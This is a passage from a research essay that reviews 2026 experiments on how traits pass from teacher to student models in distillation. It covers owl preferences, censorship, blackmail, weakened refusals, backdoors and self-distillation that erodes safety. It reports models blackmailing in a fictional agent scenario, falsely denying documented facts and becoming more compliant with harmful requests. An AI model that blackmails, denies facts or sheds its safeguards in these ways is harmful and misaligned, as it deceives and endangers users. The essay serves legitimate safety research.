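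Vo and colleagues also fitted a constant factor to all ten generations of each lineage. They obtained 0.900, 0.930 and 0.913, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.826 to 0.944, 0.857 to 0.977 and 0.855 to 0.950. All three intervals exclude 1, so the trait does fade. But the intervals reflect only the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers, not how much the factor would vary if somebody trained the same lineages again. They also assume that the factor is constant, which fits the second lineage poorly. Applying the fitted factor to the observed rate of 58 per cent at generation one gives 30 per cent at generation ten, but the students scored 18 per cent.

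The decay may instead be slowing down. Suppose that the trait falls towards a floor of 20 per cent. A curve with this floor and the same endpoints is

score(k) = 0.20 + 0.356 × 0.68^(k−1)

where *k* is the generation. A power law, in which every doubling of the generation number costs the same proportion, can also pass through both endpoints, but it eventually falls to zero. The table compares these curves with the observed scores. The average retention that Vo and colleagues report for generations one to five is 0.86 per step, which implies a score of about 30 per cent at generation five.

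| Curve | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor of 0.86 from the teacher | 86% | 46% | 21% | 4% |
| Constant factor of 0.90 from generation 1 | 56% | 36% | 21% | 7% |
| Floor of 20%, factor of 0.68 | 56% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Power law from generation 1 | 56% | 28% | 21% | 16% |
| Observed | 55.6% | about 30% | 21.1% | |

The intermediate score fits the slowing curves slightly better than the constant factor. With 180 answers, the standard error at 30 per cent is at least 3.4 points, so the constant factor's prediction is less than two standard errors from the score. The floor and the power law predict the same value at generation five, but the floor implies that the trait is permanent, while the power law implies that it disappears.

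When Vo and colleagues estimated the floor from their data, they got 23 per cent, which is higher than the score they observed at generation ten. The floor model had a better Akaike score than the constant-factor model, at −68.0 against −64.2. This measure rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. But with only ten data points, the usual small-sample correction adds 8 to the floor model's score and 4 to the constant-factor model's, which makes them almost equal. The researchers treat the floor as a hypothesis.

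The controls make a floor unlikely if the linear model holds. In that model, a floor of 0.20 with a slope of 0.68 requires b = 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.064, so a student whose parent had no preference for owls would still mention them in about 6 per cent of its answers. The base model never did in 300 attempts, and the control lineage's probe scores showed no sign of a preference either. If b is close to zero and the slope is below 1, the trait can only decline towards zero. A floor would instead require a curve, with retention rising towards 1 as the trait weakens. Lineages could then settle at 20 per cent or at zero, depending on where they began.

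A simpler explanation for slowing decay, with little evidence so far, is that owls disappear quickly from the answers to some prompts and slowly from others. The average would then fall fast at first and more slowly later. In three lineages, the number of prompts with at least one mention of owls fell from 16, 15 and 18 out of 20 to 6, 7 and 9, but simulations in which the trait faded proportionally on every prompt mostly reproduced this pattern.

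The probe scores are less noisy, and their decline clearly slows. A power law fitted to generations one to seven predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 of the teacher's score for the next three generations, and the observed values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If the same law continued, the score at generation one hundred would still be 0.45 of the teacher's.

Whatever the right curve is, retention over one step is a poor guide to retention over ten. Assuming that the first retention ratio, 0.556, held at every step would lead to a prediction that 0.3 per cent of answers would mention owls at generation ten. The actual share was about 75 times as high.

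### Why the two measurements disagree

Qwen2.5 normally runs with a short system prompt, an instruction before the conversation that names the model and describes it as a helpful assistant. Vo and colleagues trained the lineages with this system prompt. When they removed it for testing, the generation-ten students mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, but the probe was positive on every prompt.

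The same thing happened much earlier in the chain. Without the system prompt, the teachers still mentioned owls in 80 per cent of their answers, but their immediate students did so in only 2 of 180. The retention ratio of the first step is therefore about 0.014 without the system prompt, compared with 0.556 with the default prompt. A researcher who tested only with an empty system prompt would have concluded that the trait almost vanished in one generation.

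Students seem to associate the trait with the context in which they trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the system prompt in single-step experiments. In one, students trained with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. They mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 per cent of their answers under that prompt, but in no more than about 1 per cent under Qwen's own. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent. Students trained and tested without a system prompt reached 19.9 per cent, so an empty prompt doesn't always prevent transfer.

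The probe results suggest that an owl-related change remains in the students even when they don't mention owls. With the empty prompt, the probe's reading was about 30 per cent of its value under the default prompt. Vo and colleagues also calculated the difference between each generation-ten student's activations and the base model's, then added it to the activations of an untouched base model. With an empty system prompt, the altered model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers. Differences from the control and extinguished lineages never had this effect.

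This fits Blank, Bhatia and colleagues' account of subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to a model's activations. Student models trained on the prompted model's output learn a similar vector. When the researchers undid the student's shift along that vector, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

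But the probe score doesn't measure how much the students like owls. With the default prompt, the extinguished lineage scored 15 to 18 per cent of its teacher's value even though its students had not taken up the trait. The difference added in the steering test was also very large, at 93 per cent of the typical size of the activations in that layer, so the test shows only that the students' internal changes can produce talk of owls, not that they normally would. Building the probe also requires the teachers, so an auditor who didn't know which trait to look for could not use it.

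The keyword screen can also miss part of what a student picks up from its teacher. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on a teacher's output changed a student's probability of naming each of 30 related traits. In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A teacher that prefers emerald might mainly make its student prefer green. A screen for "emerald" alone would miss that, so a retention ratio based on it can be too low.

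### Which teachers pass the trait on

The figures from the ten-generation chain come from lineages in which the trait was passed on. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every answer on the test, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The researchers had picked one of the three main teachers in advance and chose the other two because so much of their data passed the filter.

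This selection matters because the amount of surviving data affects retention in the first step. When the researchers cut a good teacher's data to 444 examples, the number that the extinguished lineage had, its students mentioned owls in 3.9 per cent of answers, compared with 36.7 per cent when they trained on all the data. Both rates come from the same set of prompts, which differed from those in the main experiment. Two of the eight teachers lost more than 97 per cent of their data. If such teachers pass on almost nothing and the others resemble the three in the study, average retention in the first step would be about 0.42 rather than 0.56, though eight teachers are too few for a precise estimate.

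Filtering can therefore reverse the usual relation between parent and successor. A teacher that writes about owls even when asked for numbers shows the trait more widely, but the filter removes more of its data, so it may pass on less of the trait. Cloud and colleagues removed this effect by keeping the amount of data constant. A retention slope measured their way would describe a different process from one measured in a chain that uses every example left after filtering.

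### Is subliminal learning an artefact of low-rank training?

All of these lineages used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. This takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix, and Vo and colleagues used a rank of 16. If subliminal learning depends on LoRA, the slow decay may be weak evidence about other kinds of distillation.

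Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number lists, using low-rank training at different ranks as well as full fine-tuning. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at either end and absent with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which they regard as a clue to the mechanism.

More recent experiments contradict the stronger claim. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the peak at middle ranks by training every student at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. But low ranks need larger steps, and once the researchers tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal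 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 examples, high-rank students still had less of the trait than students that had seen 25,800 examples twice.

Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students of a cat-loving teacher still generated more cats than the original model after full fine-tuning. LoRA is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it can greatly affect how much a student inherits from a given amount of data. Feng and colleagues reported each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show how much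 transfer is possible rather than how much a developer who tuned for something else would get.

Vo and colleagues tried to repeat their first step with a rank of 64, but the filter was again a problem. The new teacher mentioned owls in 83 per cent of a sample of its number answers, and only 15 per cent of its data passed the filter. Its student mentioned owls in 1 of 60 answers. When they trained a rank-64 student on the same number of examples from one of the original teachers, it mentioned owls in 12.8 per cent of answers, compared with 15.0 per cent for rank-16 students. In this case the source of the data mattered more than the rank. None of the experiments with full fine-tuning went beyond one generation, so it is unknown whether the decay would slow there too.

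### Comparing teachers with different amounts of a trait

A preference for owls is harmless, and all three teachers had it to the same extent on the keyword screen. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied willingness to answer harmful requests, and gave their teachers different amounts of it. They weakened each teacher's tendency to refuse by altering its activations, then had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. A student with the same base model trained on these answers. The researchers tested everyone on 100 harmful requests and calculated

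τ = (student's rate − control student's rate)/(altered teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate)

The control student trained on answers from the unaltered teacher. The transfer ratio defined earlier compares both models with the student's score before distillation instead of with a control student. A control student is a better comparison because fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals by itself. Here the control students complied with one or two more requests than the unaltered teachers.

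Because the teachers differ, the results can also be used to estimate the retention slope, which is the change in the students divided by the change in the teachers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5, with each slope comparing a row with the one above it. The last column gives the slope in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent.

| Teacher's harmful answers | Student's harmful answers | Transfer ratio τ | Slope | Slope in log-odds |
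|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (unaltered) | 6% | | | |
| 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 2.1 | 0.90 |

The slope of 2.1 in the last row means that a difference between two teachers, measured in points, more than doubled in their students. In log-odds the slope is below 1. The two measures differ because the teachers were close to the top of the scale, where even a large change in disposition can add only a few points. The estimate of 2.1 is also imprecise, because it divides by a difference of nine points that has a standard error of almost five. Small differences also make the ratio τ unreliable. The mildest alteration raised the Qwen2.5 teacher's rate from 4 to 5 per cent and the student's from 6 to 7, which gives a τ of 1.00 based on a change of one request in each model.

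Llama-2, the other model in the study, behaved differently. When the teacher complied with 45 per cent of harmful requests, its student complied with 5 per cent. When the teachers' compliance reached 94 and 97 per cent, their students' compliance jumped to 25 and 33 per cent, though 19 per cent of the outputs from the most heavily altered teacher were garbled.

In both models, then, students inherit a larger share of the error from a bad teacher than from a mildly bad one. A basin of attraction with an edge would need a curve of this general shape, but it would also need some students to be worse than their teachers. Apart from differences of one or two points near the bottom of the scale, every student here was safer than its teacher. If students passed on their faults in the same way, a Qwen2.5 lineage that started at 92 per cent would fall to 60, then to about 25, then to about 13. Konig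 and colleagues ran only one round, so they did not test this assumption, and in the owl lineages students passed on a larger share of their trait than the original teachers did.

### Traits in plain sight

When nobody removes the trait from the training data, it can last longer. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, bad financial advice and a mystical tone they call "bliss". For each trait, they trained a first model on a few examples and had it answer open-ended questions about everyday problems. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and used that copy's answers to train the next one. Another language model scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100.

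The traits mostly faded or stayed constant. With enough examples, bliss persisted for at least 20 generations, and 250 answers per generation may be enough to keep it stable. With about 20,000 or more number lists, the owl lineages lost almost half of their trait in the first step. The two traits' scores aren't comparable, but it makes sense that text openly displaying a trait would pass on more of it per example than number lists would.

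We can't estimate the retention slope from a lineage whose scores stay constant, as they do here, but comparing lineages that start with different amounts of bliss could let us estimate it.

Traits occasionally became stronger. Roe and colleagues counted a lineage as amplifying if its score rose at least 15 points above the first model's at generation four or later. This happened in 12 of 270 runs in which the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers. Amplification was also hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated cases of it from the question-and-answer experiments with new random seeds, 43 of 170 repeats amplified with the original first model, but only 1 of 170 did when they retrained that model. In one experiment on superstitious optimism, 24 initial examples led to amplification while 26 led to decay. The models that amplified also tended to break down, and one eventually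 answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

These results make it unlikely that R is reliably above 1 in this kind of chain. Individual lineages still varied, and the trait sometimes grew and sometimes decayed from the same first model. With only a few dozen examples per generation, chance strongly affects what the next model learns.

Amplification was much more common with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. When they continued training the same weights, traits grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes until they reached an extreme. When they restarted each generation from the original weights, growth mostly disappeared, and in the one exception it stopped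 after the second generation.

This training rewards each model for being less like the original, so each round further reinforces a trait that sets the two apart. Inherited weights allow these effects to add up, but keeping the weights wasn't enough by itself. The researchers found no amplification when they repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without resetting it.

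## Did the student inherit the trait from its teacher?

A student can be as sycophantic as its teacher without having learned sycophancy from it. Both may have picked it up from similar prompts, web text or training methods. Companies reuse much of their data and many of their methods from one model to the next, so successive releases would resemble each other even if R were zero.

### How geneticists separate inheritance from environment

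Tall parents tend to have tall children, but the resemblance may come from diet as well as genes. Quantitative genetics, the study of how measurable traits pass between generations, has two standard tools for this problem. In parent-offspring regression, researchers measure a trait in many families, plot the offspring's values against the parents' and fit a line. The slope is the equivalent of R.

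That slope is too high if parents and offspring share an environment that differs between families. Suppose a successor's error is R × e + c, where *e* is the parent's error and *c* is the contribution of the prompts and other training conditions. The fitted slope is then

R + (covariance of e and c)/(variance of e)

If the same conditions also add *c* to the parent's error and account for half the variance among parents, the second term is 0.5. A true slope of 0.2 then appears as 0.7, no matter how many lineages the researchers measure.

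Cross-fostering removes the second term. Biologists swap newborn animals between families, for example by moving chicks to another nest. If the chicks grow up to resemble biological parents they never met, the resemblance must come from their genes or from something in the egg. The equivalent in distillation is to have different teachers answer the same prompts, then train a separate copy of the same student on each teacher's answers. The prompts, the student's starting weights and the training recipe stay fixed, so they can't explain a difference between the students.

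*Imprinting* (2026) comes close to the pure form of this experiment. It describes two teachers, both made by training Qwen3-32B on the same scenarios but towards opposite tendencies. Both teachers then gave correct answers to the same reasoning and knowledge questions. The harm-accepting teacher's student later accepted a risk of human harm, while the other teacher's student chose the safer option.

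Researchers can also vary the prompts and the teacher together. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, November 2026) trained six copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one for each combination of two teachers and three datasets. One teacher was the original model, and the other was a variant that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. The variant's students learned to rationalise too. This could happen even when their training data contained only dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so a filter for broken rules would have found nothing to remove.

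### Three traits in Gemini

In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda swapped the teachers of a much larger commercial model. Their Google DeepMind study, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, versions of Google's Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the released models on most safety tests.

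Engels and Nanda started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned copies of it on the same 10,000 prompts, taken from the training data of the open model Olmo 3, and varied only the source of the answers. One copy was trained on Olmo's original training answers, which two other open models had written, and the others were trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

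The researchers then tested for three traits that Gemini has and Olmo lacks. The first is date confusion, or doubt that the year is 2026, which they measured by asking the model to summarize documents dated 2026. The second is blackmail, which they tested with a fictional scenario that gives an AI agent an opportunity to blackmail someone. The third is negative emotion, which they tested by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong and having another model rate its distress from 0 to 10.

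Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the answers, but not when the students learned from Olmo's original answers. The scores of Kimi's and GLM's students also tended to follow their teachers' scores. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's own to Olmo's, but changing the teacher made little difference. Negative emotion also depended on pretraining, since Olmo's pretrained model scored much lower than Gemini's after fine-tuning on the same data. Comparing only Gemini 3.1 Pro with its student could therefore have suggested that the student inherited all three traits.

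Students were less confused about dates than their teachers, but they blackmailed more often. The prompts and the pretrained model could have added new error, so the higher blackmail rate doesn't show that R is above 1 for blackmail.

Engels and Nanda next swapped teachers on only some of the prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. Students became confused about dates when Gemini answered these prompts and Olmo answered the rest, but not when the teachers were reversed. The same pattern held for blackmail with the 540 prompts that led to role-play. Yet when the researchers deleted either group of prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the corresponding trait hardly changed.

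Deletion probably doesn't work because the student still generalises from the teacher's other answers, whereas replacement answers show it a different way to behave. So removing a trait by exchanging answers does not prove that the trait came only from the exchanged prompts. If it had, deleting them would have worked too. Blackmail in particular seems to have many possible sources. It increased even when Gemini answered just 89 prompts, all from a safety dataset and all ones that Gemini or Olmo had refused.

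Deleting examples of a trait is therefore a poor way to test whether the student inherited it from its teacher. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that deletion also had little effect on most of the habits they studied in Olmo, such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. A researcher who deletes every visible example of a trait and sees no change might conclude that the training answers were not responsible, when the teacher's remaining answers were enough to pass it on.

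### Retention depends on the trait, the teacher and the student

An independent researcher has since repeated the work with publicly available models and 20,000 prompts of the same kind. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, summarises the results as showing that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship all passed from teacher to student, even after filtering.

The blackmail teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did so in 4.7 per cent of runs before it trained on Gemma's answers and 25.8 per cent afterwards. The transfer ratio is (25.8 − 4.7)/(100 − 4.7), or about 0.22. But when a pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B learned from the same teacher, it blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of runs, so its transfer ratio was about zero. It isn't clear why the students differed, since both engaged with the scenario and both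 were unreliable at using the email tool.

Role-play again mattered most. It featured in 844 of the 20,000 prompts, and deleting those left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26.2 per cent. The rate fell to 8.7 per cent when the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, rewrote the answers to them. Changing the teacher for 4 per cent of the prompts thus removed about four-fifths of the increase.

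Censorship transferred much more strongly. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, falsely denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts. A pretrained Llama-3.2-3B denied about 1 per cent before distillation and 35 per cent afterwards, so it gained 34 of the 43 points that had separated it from the teacher, a transfer ratio of 0.79. A classifier judged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples to be about sensitive Chinese topics, so removing them made no real difference.

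This ratio lacks an important control: a student trained on an honest teacher's answers to the same 20,000 prompts. Without it, we can't tell how many of the denials came from Qwen and how many from training a small model to answer confidently. Another experiment added 660 questions about China. When Qwen answered them, the student's rate of false denials rose to 48 per cent, and when the more honest Gemma 3 27B answered them, it fell to about 5 per cent. The teacher clearly matters on those questions, but honest answers could correct false denials whatever their origin, so the control would still be useful.

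A pretrained Qwen model that learned from Gemma 3 27B, which is prone to despair, expressed more distress than one that learned from Llama 3.1 70B. This was still true after a filter removed the 1,011 answers with any sign of negative emotion. The teacher had barely affected this trait in Gemini, so we can't use a single retention slope for a trait across every pair of models.

A transfer ratio can change even when the teacher and student have the same architecture. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* used five versions of a small model that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each version taught every version, including itself. A tendency to talk about entertainment passed mainly between two of the five, and sharing starting weights did not consistently increase transfer.

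*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) confirmed that hidden traits transfer less between different models. More data can partly make up for this. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its output. After 100,000 examples, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked GPT as its most likely identity. The comparison students learned from an unaltered Qwen.

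What a student inherits also depends on the form of the training signal. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' word probabilities could pick up much more. A rare conditional behaviour may leave few traces in a sample of text but still affect the probabilities.

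### Why did one company find no transfer?

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) reported in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* that a student model trained at the AI company CTGT inherited no censorship from its teacher. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on financial reasoning by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. To test for censorship, they paired each question on a sensitive Chinese topic with a similar one about another country. For example, they paired the Tiananmen killings with those in Gwangju, South Korea. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100 for censorship.

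On 76 pairs of political questions, DeepSeek scored 45.45 points higher on the Chinese topics than on their counterparts. The gap for GPT-OSS was 0.43 points before distillation and −1.39 afterwards, giving a transfer ratio of −0.04, which is effectively zero. Another copy of GPT-OSS, trained on its own corrected reasoning instead of DeepSeek's, had a gap of 0.26. CTGT tested its own model, but the comparison between teachers is a good one, and the company has published the questions, scoring code and models.

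The prompts could explain why this result differs so much from the Llama student's 0.79. CTGT used only financial problems, while the Llama student was trained on answers on a wide range of subjects. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may transmit the censorship, and financial problems would produce few of those.

The students also differed greatly. GPT-OSS was a large model already trained as an assistant, while the Llama model was small and had only been pretrained. A trained assistant may be harder to change on subjects absent from the new data, but this can't be a general rule, because blackmail transferred to Nemotron, a trained assistant, and not to the pretrained Qwen model. The teachers and scoring methods differed too. CTGT's judges counted evasive answers as censorship, while the Llama figures include only false denials.

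The experiments changed all of these things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. A direct test would train eight students, one for each combination of the two kinds of student, the two kinds of prompt, and a censoring or honest teacher. Until somebody does this, CTGT's result is good evidence about financial distillation into GPT-OSS but weak evidence about anything broader.

### When students are less safe than their teachers

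The students in Konig and colleagues' experiments were mostly safer than the teachers whose refusals the researchers had weakened. Other students have been less safe than a well-behaved teacher. The same linear process can produce both results, as it did for the two lineages whose errors approached 0.10, one from above and the other from below.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to use a safe teacher to make three students safer. They trained the students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get past a model's safety training. On a separate test in ten languages, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of prompts. After training, the students' rates rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7 to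 8.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B, though the change for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant.

The transfer ratio for Gemma, 16.6/(−1.9) or about −8.7, is useless as a measure of inheritance because the student moved away from the teacher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation magnified o1-mini's few weaknesses, but they had no second teacher to test this. They have better evidence that what they call "boundary" cases contributed to the damage. These answers, about a third of o1-mini's total, discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply refusing. Removing them reduced or reversed the damage. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, so the training probably did some general harm unrelated to the teacher's own safety.

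Even the format of the training text can matter. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small models from larger ones of the same family, using harmless instructions. For teacher and student separately, they varied whether the text was plain or in a chat template, which marks who is speaking. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded for two of the students on different tests.

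| Teacher's format | Student's format | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| Plain | Plain | 19.2 | 29.8 |
| Chat | Plain | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Plain | Chat | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4 | 39.8 |

These figures suggest that the damage depends more on the combination of the teacher's and student's formats than on the student's format alone, which Budathoki and colleagues conclude is the main cause. Switching the Gemma student to the chat format changed its rate by −0.9 points when the teacher used plain text and by +34.5 points when the teacher used the chat format. An experimenter who began with both models in plain text and switched one format at a time would have judged both changes harmless. The teacher's weights were the same throughout, but someone who saw only the last row might have blamed the teacher's alignment.

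*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested seven teacher models and six students, which learned from the teachers' written reasoning about why to refuse harmful requests. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its word probabilities tended to be closer to those it had before distillation, which suggests that much of the remaining misbehaviour came from the original student model.

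Pathmanathan and Huang used a safety classifier to filter the teachers' answers before training, which removed the most obvious way for an unsafe teacher to affect its student. The slope could be higher in a pipeline without such a filter, so this result isn't necessarily evidence for a low R.

### An experiment to estimate the slope

The experiments by Konig and colleagues already have most of the right structure, with six levels of teacher error and one student at each. A straight line fitted to their results has a slope of 0.53 for Qwen2.5 (standard error 0.08) and 0.30 for Llama-2 (standard error 0.05). Both relationships clearly curve, so these slopes are averages. With only one student per teacher, we also can't separate the effect of a particular teacher from chance in training.

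A better experiment would use ten teachers with errors evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.86 (a standard deviation of about 0.26). The researchers could create them by weakening a model's refusals to different degrees, as Konig and colleagues did. All ten would answer the same prompts. Two copies of the same student model would train on each teacher's answers, with different random seeds, and every student would train on the same number of answers. The researchers would then score all 20 students with the same audit and regress the students' errors on their teachers' errors.

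The standard error of the slope is approximately

s/(σ × √n)

where *s* is the noise in the students' errors, σ is the standard deviation of the teachers' errors and *n* is the number of students. With s = 0.08, this is 0.08/(0.26 × √20), or about 0.07. The noise figure is an assumption, though the scatter around the Qwen2.5 line is similar, at 0.07. It would depend on the trait. Nemotron's blackmail rate ranged from 21 to 31 per cent over three training runs, while repeated runs of Qwen3-8B in Zhang and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points.

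A standard error of 0.07 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.14 on either side of the estimate. That would usually be narrow enough to tell a slope of 0.8 from 1, but not a slope of 0.9. The researchers would need about 75 students to have an 80 per cent chance of telling 0.9 from 1.

Adding teachers is better than training more students for each one, because all students of one teacher share its peculiarities and extra students don't average them out. Two teachers with the same error rate can have different effects, as the owl experiments showed when some teachers' number lists mostly failed the filter. The table gives the standard error for 20 students both when all of the noise variance arises separately in each student and when half of it comes from the teachers.

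| Design | All noise from students | Half from teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 teachers, 5 students each | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 10 teachers, 2 students each | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 20 teachers, 1 student each | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Using twenty teachers would give the most precise estimate, but training two students per teacher would let the researchers measure how much of the noise comes from each source. Although noise in the teachers' own scores flattens the slope, the teachers differ so widely that, with 500 audit prompts each, this noise would lower the estimate by less than 1 per cent.

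Weakening a teacher's refusals might also make its answers worse in other ways, as with Llama-2's garbled text, and learning from those flaws might make a student less safe. One check is to make a second set of teachers by fine-tuning and see whether the slope is the same. Another is to mix the answers of a good and a bad teacher in different proportions. Engels and Nanda did this with Gemini's and Olmo's answers and found that date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while even a small share produced a lot of blackmail. Mixtures are easy to make, but training on a mixture with half its answers from a very bad teacher is not equivalent to training on a mediocre teacher's answers.

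It would also help to give the teachers several different traits and score every student on all of them. Fine-tuning on almost anything shifts many traits at once. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* deals with this by fitting

score = average + student effect + trait effect + γ × (1 if the student's teacher had this trait, otherwise 0) + noise

where each score is the change from the untrained model. The student effect captures a student that rises on everything, and the trait effect captures a trait that rises in everyone. What remains, γ, is the extra rise in the trait of the student's own teacher. For three topics (business, politics and entertainment) in a small model, γ was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.045. This is good evidence of inheritance, but γ isn't R, because it doesn't take account of how strongly each teacher had the trait.

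The ten-teacher experiment is precise because it includes teachers far worse than any company would knowingly release, and the curves for Qwen2.5 and Llama-2 suggest that the slope is lower among better teachers. If the ten teachers had errors between 0.01 and 0.05, the standard deviation of those errors would be 0.013. Keeping the standard error at 0.07 with 20 students would then require the noise to fall from 0.08 to 0.004. Even if retraining added no noise, that would take about 1,800 audit prompts per student. Sampling error from an audit of the same size for each teacher would also lower the estimated slope by about 9 per cent.

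## Does alignment hold when a model trains on its own outputs?

In the teacher-swapping experiments, the teacher stayed the same while the student learned. A model in recursive self-distillation is its own teacher, so every change in its behaviour also changes the outputs it trains on next.

A language model typically answers better when it has extra context, such as feedback on an earlier attempt. Developers use self-distillation to train the model to keep that improvement without the context, as Kara and Ersoy (2026) explain in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. In the off-policy version, the model writes an answer with the context in view, then learns to give the same word probabilities when it sees only the prompt. In the on-policy version, the model writes the answer from the prompt alone, then learns to match the probabilities it would give the words in that answer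 if it could see the context.

### Progressive misalignment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this on Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, two open-weight models with about 14 billion weights each. The training used 20 harmful prompts about subjects such as weapons, theft and hacking. At first the models refused these prompts or answered them safely. Qwen3 usually refused in a sentence or two, while Phi-4 often changed the subject to something harmless, such as home security.

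The extra context was one of three short, fixed cues. Two, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", were harmless, and the third, "Do not help with my request", served as a control. When the researchers added the harmless cues to the original models' prompts, compliance with harmful requests stayed about the same or fell, so these cues weren't jailbreaks.

The researchers tested the trained models on two benchmarks that didn't include the training prompts. SORRY-Bench measures how many of 440 unsafe requests a model complies with, and StrongREJECT scores the harmfulness of its answers to 313 others. Before the training, Phi-4 already complied with 26 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen3 with 31 per cent.

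After off-policy training with "Excellent", these rates rose to 94 and 97 per cent. "I like Owls" had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's rate to 89 per cent. On-policy training with "Excellent" had a smaller effect, with final rates between 47 and 57 per cent. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same. None of this training reduced the models' scores in school mathematics or instruction following, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

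The effect also grew with model size. Among six Qwen3 models, the smallest (0.6 billion weights) became slightly safer, while compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion weights).

In a more realistic experiment, another language model, instructed to be positive about every answer, played a friendly user and praised even refusals. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent with on-policy training. The simulated user would have kept praising answers after they became unsafe, so developer correction was zero. A user who objected to unsafe answers might have produced a different result.

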